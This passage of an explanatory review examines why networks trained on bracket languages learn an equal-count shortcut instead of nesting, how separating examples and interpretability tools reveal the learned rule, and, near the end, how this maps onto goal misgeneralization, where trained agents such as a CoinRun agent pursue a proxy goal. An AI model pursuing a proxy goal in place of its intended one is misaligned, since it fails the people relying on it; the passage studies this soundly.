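Murty and colleagues obtained the Dyck-20 result using 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. They tested whether networks could choose the correct type of closing bracket in strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets was absent from the training data. Accuracy on these strings continued to improve long after accuracy on familiar patterns had levelled off. This is evidence of late learning on brackets, but the test did not compare nesting with a specific alternative rule such as equal-count.

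The numbers from the English experiments may not carry over to Dyck-1. Centre embedding is a form of nesting, and half of the strings in Li and colleagues' Dyck-1 training set are correctly nested. Those strings have many thousands of different nesting patterns, far more than the 50 trees that were enough in English. Even so, many networks learned equal-count and few followed either rule exactly, so nested examples and variety are not enough on their own.

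The labels may account for the difference. A language model has to use the structure of a sentence to predict the words inside it, while a bracket classifier gives one answer at the end and can get it right by comparing totals. Training time may also matter. The bracket networks saw one million examples, compared with about 2.4 million in the standard question experiments, and almost half had not settled on a rule when training ended. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the classification task and the filter, varying only the number of distinct nested strings, and training for longer.

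## What do separating examples, longer examples and extra supervision add?

The bracket data fit both rules only because experimenters filtered out the separating examples. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets, 184,756 (17.6%) have equal counts, and 10 in 11 of those are separating examples. That is 167,960 strings, or 16% of the total. A random sample of 27 strings of length 20, labelled by the nested rule, would have a 99% chance of including at least one that equal-count gets wrong.

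Separating examples make up 21% of strings of length 10 and 12% of strings of length 40. Strings of odd length never have equal counts, so a sample that mixes odd and even lengths contains about half as many separating examples. A designer who can label strings by the nested rule can still find plenty of them.

### How few separating examples are enough?

One separating example is logically enough to rule out equal-count, because equal-count accepts `))((` and the correct label is "reject". But a network could still follow equal-count on other strings and memorise that one as an exception.

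The free-energy formula gives a rough idea of the number needed. Suppose a dataset of 200,000 strings has 100,000 nested strings and k separating examples. A network that only compares totals can't tell these two groups apart, so it gives them all the same probability of being nested. Its loss is lowest when that probability is 100,000/(100,000 + k), and its total extra loss is then

100,000 · ln(1 + k/100,000) + k · ln(1 + 100,000/k).

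In the same units, an LLC that is lower by 1 is worth ln 200,000, or about 12.2.

| Separating examples in 200,000 | Extra loss for equal-count | LLC advantage this cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 102 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 791 | 65 |

An LLC advantage of 0.5 made equal-count 450 times as likely as nesting on ambiguous data. In theory, a single separating example would more than cancel that advantage. Real training may need many more, because the calculation ignores networks that follow equal-count and memorise the exceptions. These networks have no extra loss, and gradient descent might find one of them first.

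In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the pretrained language model RoBERTa on data that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, adding separating examples at rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. Versions pretrained on more text needed fewer separating examples to adopt the grammatical rule. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021), Lovering and colleagues found that the number needed depends on how easily a model can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on a Dyck language, so it is unknown how many separating examples would reliably lead a model to learn the nested rule.

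Work on addition provides a case where separating examples are possible but rare. A transformer that writes the leftmost digit of a sum first has to account for a carry that may come from far to the right. A carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A shortcut that looks only three places to the right is therefore wrong for about one digit in 2,000.

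Zhou and colleagues tested transformers on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries, using letters in the input to mark matching digits. Networks trained on shorter sums of random numbers failed on these, although they could handle longer sums with ordinary carries. Zhou and colleagues then made new training sums by picking a carry-chain length uniformly at random and choosing numbers to fit it. Networks trained on these sums generalized to the 50-digit sums with the longest chains. Both datasets had correct labels, but only the second had enough long chains for the shortcut to substantially raise the training loss.

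### Which invalid strings should a network train on?

Random strings are the easiest negative examples to produce, but Butoi and colleagues warn that many look so unlike valid strings that a network can reject them without learning the underlying algorithm. They therefore generate only half of their negatives at random. They make the other half by inserting, replacing or deleting symbols, usually just a few, in valid strings, and they discard any result that is still valid.

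Near misses can be hard even for a network that has trained on many of them. On Dyck-2-3, which has two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, Butoi and colleagues' best transformer had its highest loss on invalid strings one or two edits from a valid one. The recurrent networks were almost perfect on this language.

For Dyck-1, a string one edit away from a nested string is never a separating example. Adding or removing a bracket makes the counts differ by one, and flipping a bracket makes them differ by two, so both rules reject the result. These strings can still influence which rule a network learns, as the "almost nested" strings did, but they can't rule out equal-count. Turning a nested string into a separating example takes at least two edits, such as flipping one opening and one closing bracket.

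The table shows what different negatives leave undetermined when all the positives are nested strings.

| Negatives | Share that are separating examples | Wrong rule that still fits all or nearly all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random, without equal-count strings | none | equal-count |
| Random, length 20 | 16% | equal-count plus depth checks near both ends |
| Nested strings with one bracket flipped | none | equal-count |
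| Nested strings made invalid by exchanging an opening and a closing bracket | all | depth never falls below zero, whatever the final total |

In the second row, a network that compares totals and checks the depth at the first three and last three symbols would be wrong on only about 1% of random strings. The last row has the opposite problem from the filtered data, because every string in it has equal counts. A network could therefore ignore the totals, and would then accept `(((`.

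Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, avoid both gaps with a mixture. They start with random strings a third of the time and nested strings the rest, then exchange some pairs of brackets in half of the strings and, independently, flip some brackets in half of them. Exchanges keep the counts equal and flips usually don't, so the data test both parts of the nested rule.

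On strings of up to 60 brackets, two-layer transformers with only 16 numbers per position reached a median accuracy of 100% over ten runs. So did much wider transformers in which training changed only the input and output layers and the rest kept its random initial values. The nested rule is therefore not especially hard for two-layer transformers to fit when the data include separating examples. These were in-distribution tests, though, so they don't show how the networks would do on longer strings.

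Fully trained wide transformers had a median accuracy of only 92.3%, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to poorly chosen training settings. Wide transformers in which only the output layer was trainable had the same median. The medians could match because both groups learned the same shortcut. Equal-count is one candidate, because it would be wrong only on the separating examples, but accuracy alone can't confirm that they learned it.

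Efforts to remove one cue can also introduce another. In *LLMs vs Leetcode (Part 1 & 2)*, a tutorial for programmers, the blogger boluben tried to make all string lengths and nesting depths equally common. The tutorial uses only even-length strings, so that a network can't reject strings just for having an odd length, and creates negative examples by flipping brackets in nested strings. It doesn't report which rule the network learned.

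The tutorial's code builds each nested string by joining simple blocks such as `()`, `(())` and `((()))`. It can produce `(())()` but never `(()())`, where two pairs sit side by side inside another. At length 20, it can produce only 512 of the 16,796 nested strings. A network could therefore fit the data perfectly with a narrower rule that accepts only rows of simple blocks. Flipped brackets rule out equal-count here, but ruling out the narrower rule requires more varied positives, because no truly invalid negatives could do it.

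The depths were not equally common either. In a sample of 100,000 strings, blocks of depth one outnumbered blocks of depth five by about 25 to 1. The tutorial acknowledges the conflict, which arises because a string has room for more shallow blocks than deep ones.

### Longer strings and a mix of lengths

Longer training strings don't help rule out equal-count if the experimenter still removes the separating examples, but they do help against inexact counters. For aⁿbⁿ, a counter whose forget gate f is slightly below 1 ends with an error of about n²(1 − f). If the network's threshold is 0.5, the counter works only while this error is below 0.5. If the training strings are ten times as long, the leak, 1 − f, must therefore be 100 times smaller. But if training reduces the leak only as far as those strings require, the counter remains inexact, and the length at which it fails grows only tenfold.

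The range of training lengths can matter as much as the maximum length. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to count from one number to another, so that "2, 5" is followed by 2, 3, 4, 5. When every training sequence had the same length, the networks did not generalize to other lengths at all. A network could fit such data by stopping after a fixed number of outputs, but when lengths are spread evenly from one to the maximum, it has to compare its latest output with the second number in the prompt.

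Networks trained on such a mix of lengths up to 60 were nearly perfect on sequences of up to 150. The training sequences could start and end anywhere from 0 to 155, so they covered all the numbers the networks needed, and only the sequence length was new. Longer strings are a harder test for a bracket counter, because they can take it to a depth it never reached in training.

Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on sequences placed at random positions in a longer text, as developers do with large language models. This trains every position marker, so untrained markers can't explain a failure on long inputs. Many earlier experiments on artificial tasks did not do this, which makes their failures harder to interpret.

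### Using a few extra strings to choose between networks

A designer can also keep separating examples out of training and use them to select a finished network. Ten labeled examples are enough. An equal-count network accepts all ten, while a network that rejects 90% of all separating examples has more than a 99.8% chance of rejecting at least six. On the filtered data, about one in six two-layer transformers rejected at least 90% of separating examples, so a designer would need to train 13 to have a 90% chance of getting at least one. Most of the trained networks would be discarded, but the training data would stay unchanged.

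The same idea works for functions of real numbers. Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for testing, so the test points still come from the region where the candidates agree. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compared cross-validation with testing on a narrow strip just outside that region.

Their data came from a sine wave. The candidates were a model with sine and cosine inputs, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a model with the raw input. A polynomial can fit a sine wave closely over one cycle and then diverge quickly from it. Selecting with the strip gave the correct candidate in all 300 trials, while cross-validation gave it in 81.3% of them and a polynomial in the other 56. Changing the amount of noise made little difference to either success rate.

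Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what data from inside the region can achieve. Suppose two functions differ there by at most ε, measured as a root-mean-square difference, and a researcher has n measurements with normally distributed noise of size σ. No test can guarantee a chance of choosing the correct function greater than

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and n = 100, the limit is 69%. More data raise it unless ε is zero, in which case it stays at 50%. The filtered bracket data are like this last case, since the two rules agree exactly on every string.

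The strip can be narrow. If the functions separate at a rate of at least r beyond the boundary, a strip of width √3 · ε/r is enough for their difference there to be at least ε. The rate requirement matters for counters because an LSTM that drifts slowly can match an exact counter up to 100 brackets and begin to fail only near 900, so a test on strings of 41 to 50 brackets would miss the problem.

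Butoi and colleagues similarly used longer strings in some runs, with up to 80 symbols, twice the training maximum, to adjust the learning rate, decide when to stop training and select networks. On tests with up to 500 symbols, the best transformer chosen this way scored 82% on Dyck-2-3, compared with an average of 70% for transformers guided by short strings. For LSTMs, the figures were 98% and 91%. These gaps exaggerate the benefit of the longer strings because each compares the best of 40 runs with an average of ten.

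### Labels at every step

Equal-count gives the wrong next-symbol label wherever the depth of a nested string is zero, which includes the beginning and end of every non-empty string. A set of 100,000 such strings therefore has at least 200,000 labels that equal-count gets wrong, even though none of the strings is a separating example.

This should be more than enough to rule out equal-count, but it does not ensure exact counting. The LSTMs that miscounted on strings of 1,000 brackets had learned from next-symbol labels. Lan and colleagues compare earlier studies that trained LSTMs on all the permitted next symbols, on accept-or-reject labels, or on only the symbol that actually came next. LSTMs trained in each of these ways eventually miscounted. The network that counted correctly up to n = 35,000 had also learned only from the symbol that came next, but with a description-length objective,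 so its success can't be due to more informative labels.

Butoi and colleagues tested extra labels more directly by adding next-symbol prediction, language modelling or both to classifier training, on valid strings only. Neither task consistently improved performance across 18 languages and three architectures, and training only to accept or reject strings was most often best. Next-symbol prediction was crucial for simple recurrent networks on one language, while language modelling made LSTMs worse at parity. The invalid strings already included near misses, and the study did not test filtered Dyck-1 data, where next-symbol labels would add much more information.

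Another option is to have a network write out intermediate results. Zhou and colleagues' transformers failed at parity on longer inputs when they had to answer in one step. The researchers then had them write the running parity after each 1, with letters to mark positions, so that each step required only the previous parity and the next 1. Most of these networks were perfect on inputs of length 50 once the training strings were longer than about 35.

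But the choice of intermediate result matters. Accuracy on longer lists fell when Zhou and colleagues made networks write out intermediate work for another task, finding the most common symbol in a list. That task has a short RASP-L program, but the intermediate work they chose does not.

For brackets, the obvious intermediate result is the running depth. Labelling it would train a network directly to count, but both rules use the same depth, so the labels would not favour either one. The lowest depth so far would be a better target for a designer who wants the nested rule, because the equal-count rule doesn't use it. Unlike parity, depth has no fixed set of values, so a network that never output "21" during training may be unable to do so when a longer string reaches that depth.

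### Steering between two algorithms for tracking permutations

The clearest evidence that an intermediate task can determine which algorithm a network learns comes from a different problem, tracking the order of objects as they are rearranged. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the current order after each rearrangement, or permutation. The experiments used either three objects, which have six possible orders, or five, which have 120. The data consisted of a million sequences of 100 permutations, with a tenth held out for analysis.

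The trained networks showed signs of one of two algorithms:

- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations into one, then combines the results in the same way. The stretch it covers doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even. This rules out half of the possible orders. It then uses an associative process to choose among the rest.

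Unlike equal-count and nesting, both algorithms aim at the same correct answers, so labels can't distinguish them unless the network carries one out badly. Networks with the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Networks with the parity-based algorithm could still get the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

Chance played a large part here too, as networks that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different algorithms. Architecture and initial weights also mattered, but network size had little effect. Li, Guo and Andreas compared the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, and then added various tasks before the main one.

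| Earlier training | Networks | Algorithm learned on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| None, or ordinary text | GPT-2 | about half each |
| Ordinary text | Pythia | mostly associative |
| None | Pythia | mostly parity-based |
| Predicting symbols grouped by topic | both, from random weights | always associative |
| Predicting parity | both, from random weights | parity-based |
| Ordinary text, then predicting parity | Pythia | consistently parity-based |

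The topic task used generated sequences of 100 symbols from the three-object problem. Each sequence mixed four topics, and each topic favoured different symbols. The network only had to predict the next symbol, not combine permutations. A second set of topics had the same effect. Predicting random symbols did not change the proportions, so practice with the symbols alone can't explain the result. It is less clear why learning about topics should favour the associative algorithm.

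Extra supervision can hurt even when it teaches networks something true and useful about every sequence. Teaching parity first, for example, led them to the algorithm that usually generalized less well. Adding parity as an extra target at an early layer during training had the same effect. Networks did somewhat better when that layer also had to preserve the current permutation, but they still learned the parity-based algorithm.

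The experiments used at most 12 data orders, which limits how reliable we can say this steering is. Even 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a failure rate of 22%. Still, the change in pretrained Pythia models is strong evidence of an effect, because the parity task reversed their usual preference.

Training on short sequences first had no clear effect. Li, Guo and Andreas expected this order to favour the associative algorithm, since parity might be less useful on short sequences. They trained five GPT-2 networks on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then 25, 50 and all 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-based one, much like networks trained without this curriculum. After the stage with 25 permutations, all five were perfectly accurate at that length, but only the two that later learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50.

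## Can one tell which algorithm was learned before it fails?

A designer who knows that a network follows the equal-count rule can correct it, for example by adding training strings on which that rule and the nested rule disagree. But accuracy on ordinary strings doesn't reveal the problem. If the designer has thought of the equal-count rule as a possibility, ten strings such as `))((` will show which rule the network follows. Otherwise the designer doesn't know which strings to try, and the first visible error may come when the network is in use.

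Researchers have therefore looked inside networks for evidence of which algorithm was learned, while the networks process ordinary strings. Bracket languages suit this approach because an experimenter can later check the predictions using strings on which the two algorithms give different outputs.

### Taking a bracket classifier apart

Interpretability researchers worked out by hand how a small transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets. The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and the heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. Its training data included separating examples, so equal-count alone would not have fitted them.

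The algorithm they found runs from right to left. For each position i, a head in the first layer computes pᵢ, the share of opening brackets between i and the end of the string. Later layers check that no pᵢ is above 1/2 and that p₁ is exactly 1/2, which means the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.

| | `(())` | `())(` |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1 |
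| Totals equal? | yes | yes |
| No pᵢ above 1/2? | yes | no |
| Result | accept | reject |

This is the hand-built transformer's depth ratio, computed from the end of the string instead of the beginning. If a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, an ending with more opening brackets than closing ones must follow a beginning with more closing brackets than opening ones. The network also checks that the first symbol is `(`, although any string that fails this check fails at least one of the others.

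The researchers tested their account with causal scrubbing. If a head passes on only whether the totals match, replacing its output on one string with its output on another string that gives the same answer should not affect the network's performance. They made such swaps and measured how much performance remained, on a scale where shuffled answers score 0% and the intact network scores 100%. An account without the first-symbol check scored 88%, and adding the check raised the score to 93%.

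The researchers point out that they could not have inferred from the 88% that a check was missing. The simpler account agrees with the better one on most random strings, so it scores well despite being wrong. The same results can therefore fit more than one explanation of a network, much as the same training set can fit more than one algorithm.

A fuller account, which also specified how the network computes the tests, scored 72%. The altered network was right on 82% of strings, but it was so confident when wrong that its average loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were nested, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being nested would have given a loss of only 0.57.

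The first-layer head is also inexact, because it gives some attention to the part of the string before position i. As a result, some strings that end in `(` but have far more closing brackets than opening ones pass the check on endings, but the comparison of totals rejects them. When the totals are equal, the distorted ratio is above 1/2 at exactly the same positions as the true ratio, so the combined algorithm is still correct.

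The network was 99.99% accurate on random strings but struggled with adversarial strings, which were chosen to be difficult. The researchers explained its behaviour only on random strings, so their account, though detailed, doesn't predict which adversarial strings the network gets wrong.

### Attention patterns that predict the rule

Li and colleagues had 270 networks to explain, too many to analyze by hand, so they looked for one visible sign of nesting in each. They examined each head's attention from the final marker, where the network gives its answer, to every position in the string.

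A position is a violation if the depth there is below zero. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention to every violation is above some threshold and its attention to every other position is below it, or the reverse. A violation-tracking head is one that does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. In the filtered data, all strings with both kinds of position are negative examples, because nested strings have no violations.

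Nearly all of these heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations if the string ends below zero and more to the other positions otherwise. Among networks with violation-tracking heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

The heads predicted well how a network would treat separating examples. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the separating examples, and 68% of those that rejected that many had such a head. No one-layer network had one, and in deeper networks the heads never appeared in the first layer, which fits the theory that nesting needs a second layer.

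But a network can reject half of the separating examples just by comparing totals and checking the first symbol. The heads therefore predict only that a network leans towards nesting, not that it applies the nested rule.

For familiar training settings, checking for heads may not add anything to what depth and weight decay already show. Given one network from the nested cluster and one from outside it, ranking them by the presence of a head was correct 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the training settings. For untried combinations of depth and weight decay, the heads gave the correct ranking 73% of the time, while the settings were little better than guessing.

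The heads also helped distinguish networks trained with the same settings. Li and colleagues compared networks with and without heads in each multi-layer setting that had produced mixed results. In every such setting, the median network without a head scored at or below the 25th percentile of those with one.

The researchers could also make such predictions without looking for violations, by summarising each network's attention with 15 numbers, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. A statistical model using these numbers did slightly better than the heads, at 88% for familiar settings and 75% for new ones. But it first had to learn from networks whose answers to separating examples were already known.

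The same approach was less informative on English questions. In 79 transformers trained on ambiguous questions, Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary just before the network writes the question. About 45 of the 59 networks with such a head favoured the main auxiliary on sentences that separate the two rules, as did about 8 of the 20 without one. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a network favoured the structural rule only from 67%, the rate across all 79 networks, to 76%.

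### A good predictor need not be a cause

If a violation-tracking head carries out the nested rule, disabling it should make a network worse at rejecting separating examples. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all available positions. A network could in principle still apply the nested rule after this change, since the hand-built transformer does so with equal attention.

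Flattening all the heads at once made networks with violation-detecting heads worse at rejecting separating examples, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads better at it. The sign-matching heads seemed to hinder nested behaviour, even though they were associated with it. Flattening one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions, so the result does not depend on flattening them all together.

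This finding applies to heads that Li and colleagues classified by their behaviour on separating examples. A quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to favouring violations on separating ones. When they classified heads on ordinary strings instead, removing heads of either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. A designer without separating examples would have only the second classification, in which the predictive heads do appear to support nesting on the whole.

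Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They reject the idea that the heads are leftovers from early training, like the first-symbol check, because weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common.

Flattening attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by an average of only 0.6 percentage points. Its effects on ordinary and separating strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Seeing no change on ordinary data after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component will not matter elsewhere. In the English networks, removing the predictive heads did not noticeably change either kind of accuracy.

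Causal tests can still be useful for prediction. Li and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which features with a causal role on ordinary data predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one. The bracket results show only that a component can be informative without performing the function an observer would expect.

### Very different attention can solve the same task

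About a third of the two- and three-layer networks that leaned towards nesting had no violation-tracking head, so lacking one doesn't prove that a network follows equal-count. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain mathematically why a correct network may have no recognisable pattern. They studied transformers that predict the next symbol in Dyck languages with several bracket types and a maximum depth.

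The intuitive solution works like a stack, with a head in the second layer attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues prove that much less is required. They consider two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Let s(q, x) be the score that determines how much attention position q pays to bracket x. For perfect predictions at every length, the difference

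s(q, opening bracket) − s(q, its matching closing bracket)

has to be the same for every closing bracket q. They call this the balance condition.

This is because a completed pair such as `()` has no effect on which brackets may come next. The contributions of its two brackets must therefore cancel, or enough completed pairs would outweigh the information about brackets that are still open. Each contribution is a fixed vector multiplied by eˢ, where s is the bracket's attention score. If the vectors are v and −2v, for example, the opening bracket must always receive twice as much attention as its partner, which requires a constant difference between their scores.

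The condition is necessary as long as every bracket contributes something to the output. It is also sufficient in a suitable network with a large enough feed-forward part. Equal attention to every position satisfies it, because all the differences are then zero. Many irregular patterns that don't resemble a stack also satisfy it.

Wen and colleagues found that trained transformers with at least 97% accuracy did not typically have stack-like attention. They also proved that a large random transformer can be pruned to approximate any given transformer, so inspecting one component alone may reveal little about what the whole network does.

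Their results still allow some prediction from a network's internals. Networks whose attention was closer to balanced tended to generalize better, and adding a penalty for imbalance during training improved length generalization. The balance condition combines the first layer's output with the second layer's weights, so it can't be measured from an attention map alone. It also doesn't test for the equal-count rule, because next-symbol prediction on Dyck languages already excludes that rule.

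### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network to make it easier to understand, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal values vary most. Friedman and colleagues used their two-layer transformers for 20 bracket types to test whether such simplified versions behave like the originals on unfamiliar strings.

An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position, called the query, with a list at each available position, called the key. Friedman and colleagues made a simplified copy of a network by reducing the queries and keys in its second layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four. The copy made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect but the copy often gave different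 answers, so studying only the copy would have led someone to underestimate how well the network generalized.

Another simplification had the opposite effect, making the network look more general than it was. When the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position, the copy matched the original on everything except strings deeper than those in training, where it did slightly better.

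The first method chose its four dimensions from a sample of training strings, which may explain why it lost details that matter for other strings. The second did not depend on data, but it was also misleading outside the training range. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to complete Java code when they tested those networks on other programming languages. The gaps were larger for some kinds of prediction than for others, so a good average match may hide a poor match on predictions that need an exact algorithm.

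### Reading the depth from inside a network

A probe is a small classifier trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to predict the permitted next symbols in Dyck-1 and in shuffled Dyck languages with two, four and six bracket types. They trained a separate probe for the depth of each bracket type.

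Even linear probes recovered the depth with high accuracy. As a control, Tiwari and colleagues trained the same probes on randomly reassigned depths, and accuracy fell to near chance, so the probes were not simply memorising. The method also found the depth in a transformer whose computation was known because the researchers had compiled it from a Dyck-1 program.

Tiwari and colleagues describe the result as a stack-like representation. But these languages need only a counter for each bracket type, so the result doesn't show that the networks could track the order of brackets in Dyck-2.

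A depth probe would not distinguish the two rules for Dyck-1 either. The lowest depth so far would be a better target, as it would be for extra training labels. Even then, a successful probe would show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Tiwari and colleagues make no causal claim about their depth representations.

They also took the probe's test strings from the network's training corpus, so high accuracy is weak evidence about longer strings. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows that a description can fit well over one range and poorly over a wider one. It examines how a language model represents the number of characters in a line. For counts from 20 to 150, the representations lay fairly close to a helix, which accounted for 69% of their variation. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix accounted for 18%. Fine-tuning the model to follow an ideal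 helix raised the fit to 93% over the shorter range, but only to 34% over the full one.

### Testing one step at a time

A designer can also look for a wrong algorithm without examining a network's internals, by feeding the network sequences that would never occur in training. Zhou and colleagues did this with transformers that had learned to count from one number to another. The intended algorithm outputs the first number in the prompt, then repeatedly adds one to the latest number until it reaches the second.

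The researchers replaced the correct count with random numbers and examined the network's next output at every position. Suppose the task is to count from 12 to 15, but the numbers after the prompt are 40, 7 and 15. A network that follows the algorithm should output 41 after 40 and 8 after 7, and stop after 15. A network that relies on the usual sequence of a count, or on how many numbers it has produced, may do something else.

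All the networks started with the right number and added one almost perfectly, even on sequences longer than those in training. The errors were in when they stopped. Networks trained on shorter sequences did not always stop at the right number in long tests. Those that generalized poorly also stopped too early, even on scrambled sequences of the lengths they had trained on.

This is a useful warning sign because an error at a familiar length identified a network that would fail on longer inputs. But Zhou and colleagues tested only one network for each maximum training length, and picked one that generalized well for its group. The evidence that early stopping predicts failure therefore comes from a few networks.

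For this test, the designer must be able to state what the right algorithm does at each step, even on inputs that make no sense as examples of the task, but doesn't need a list of wrong rules. For a bracket classifier, the equivalent would be to rearrange the brackets in a nested string and compare the classifier's answer with the nested rule's. Most rearrangements of a long string are separating examples, so this would expose the equal-count rule immediately, even if the designer had never thought of it.

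### Finding a failure by following the heads

A large language model may not contain a complete algorithm to compare with. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, nevertheless predicted a failure in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires estimating the number of characters since the last line break.

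The model uses several attention heads to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head multiplies the number of tokens since the break by an average length of about four characters, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%. Together the heads approximate the count well, whereas an LSTM can count exactly with a single counter.

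The researchers then examined the same heads in other kinds of text. In records of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to the symbol pair `@@`, which marks the start of a section. That makes sense there because the count may need to start from that point. This behavior suggested that `@@` would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no meaning.

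The prediction was correct. With `@@` inserted, the heads divided their attention between it and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line where one was due. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* also reports a comparison with 180 pairs of characters in the same passage. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of those were also associated with code. The more a pair drew attention away from the line break, the more it tended to reduce the probability of a new line.

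The researchers found the troublesome input by studying the mechanism, which is a more specific result than predicting which of two known rules a network follows. They needed text in which the heads behaved differently. If their sample had contained no records of code changes, the heads' behaviour on prose would not have pointed to `@@`. The comparison also used only one passage, so it doesn't show how often the model miscounts in practice.

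### What a designer has to know already

The methods differ in what they require before they can give a warning.

| Method | Networks needed | Knowledge needed | Unusual inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a network apart | one | a detailed guess at its algorithm | to check the guess where rival accounts differ |
| Violation-tracking heads | one, once a larger group has shown that the sign is reliable | the nested rule | only to establish reliability |
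| General attention statistics | a large group | which networks in the group follow which rule | to label the group |
| Depth probes | one | a quantity to look for | to test the probe beyond the training range |
| Scrambled sequences | one | the right output at each step | yes, but a program can generate them |
| Following heads into other text | one | the heads that matter for the task | varied text in which those heads change their behaviour |

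Violation-tracking heads come closest to giving a warning from ordinary data alone, but Li and colleagues could look for signs of nesting because they already knew what it was. They also needed examples that separate the two algorithms to learn that this sign was reliable. A designer would have to check its reliability again on a new task, and a similar sign was much weaker in the English networks.

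A designer with no rival rule in mind could instead train several networks on the same data from different random seeds and look for inputs they classify differently. On random strings of 20 brackets, drawn without the training filter, an equal-count network and one that rejects 90% of separating examples would give different answers for about one string in seven. Looking at those strings would soon suggest how the two rules differ. But this works only if different seeds lead to different rules. All 100 networks trained on Wang and Murfet's "almost nested" data learned equal-count, so comparing them would have revealed almost nothing.

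## How far does this carry over to intended and proxy goals in AI training?

Counting brackets instead of checking their nesting is a harmless mistake, but the bracket task interests AI safety researchers because a developer who trains an AI system to pursue a goal can face the same ambiguity. The developer rewards or demonstrates good behaviour in a limited set of situations. If another goal, known as a proxy goal, would produce the same behaviour in all of those situations, the training does not favour the intended goal.

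The two problems correspond as follows.

| Bracket task | AI training | Example: a game with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nested rule | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Equal-count rule | Proxy goal | Go to the right-hand end |
| Ambiguous data | Training situations in which both goals call for the same behaviour | Levels with the coin at the right-hand end |
| Separating examples | Situations in later use in which the goals call for different behaviour | Levels with the coin somewhere else |

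### The coin at the end of the level

The game with a coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. This agent played CoinRun, a video game where it starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

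Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal and earns little reward. An agent that got stuck would also earn little reward, but because it lacked skill. To tell the two apart, they compare how well an agent's path fits pursuing some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions. In a small maze, the resulting probability that an agent was pursuing a goal was above 0.999 for one heading to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that had only memorised a route.

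Goal misgeneralization also differs from exploiting a badly written reward, which earns a high score on that reward. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on a correct reward.

Langosco and colleagues then added separating levels, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. This greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried a different remedy, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent could then find coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared in training.

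The proxy goal was harder to remove in a maze game. A mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Cheese one square from the corner separates the two goals, but a mouse heading for the corner will often come across it anyway. The number of situations that separate the goals may therefore matter less than how much reward the mouse loses in them by following the proxy.

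### Rare situations and adversarial training

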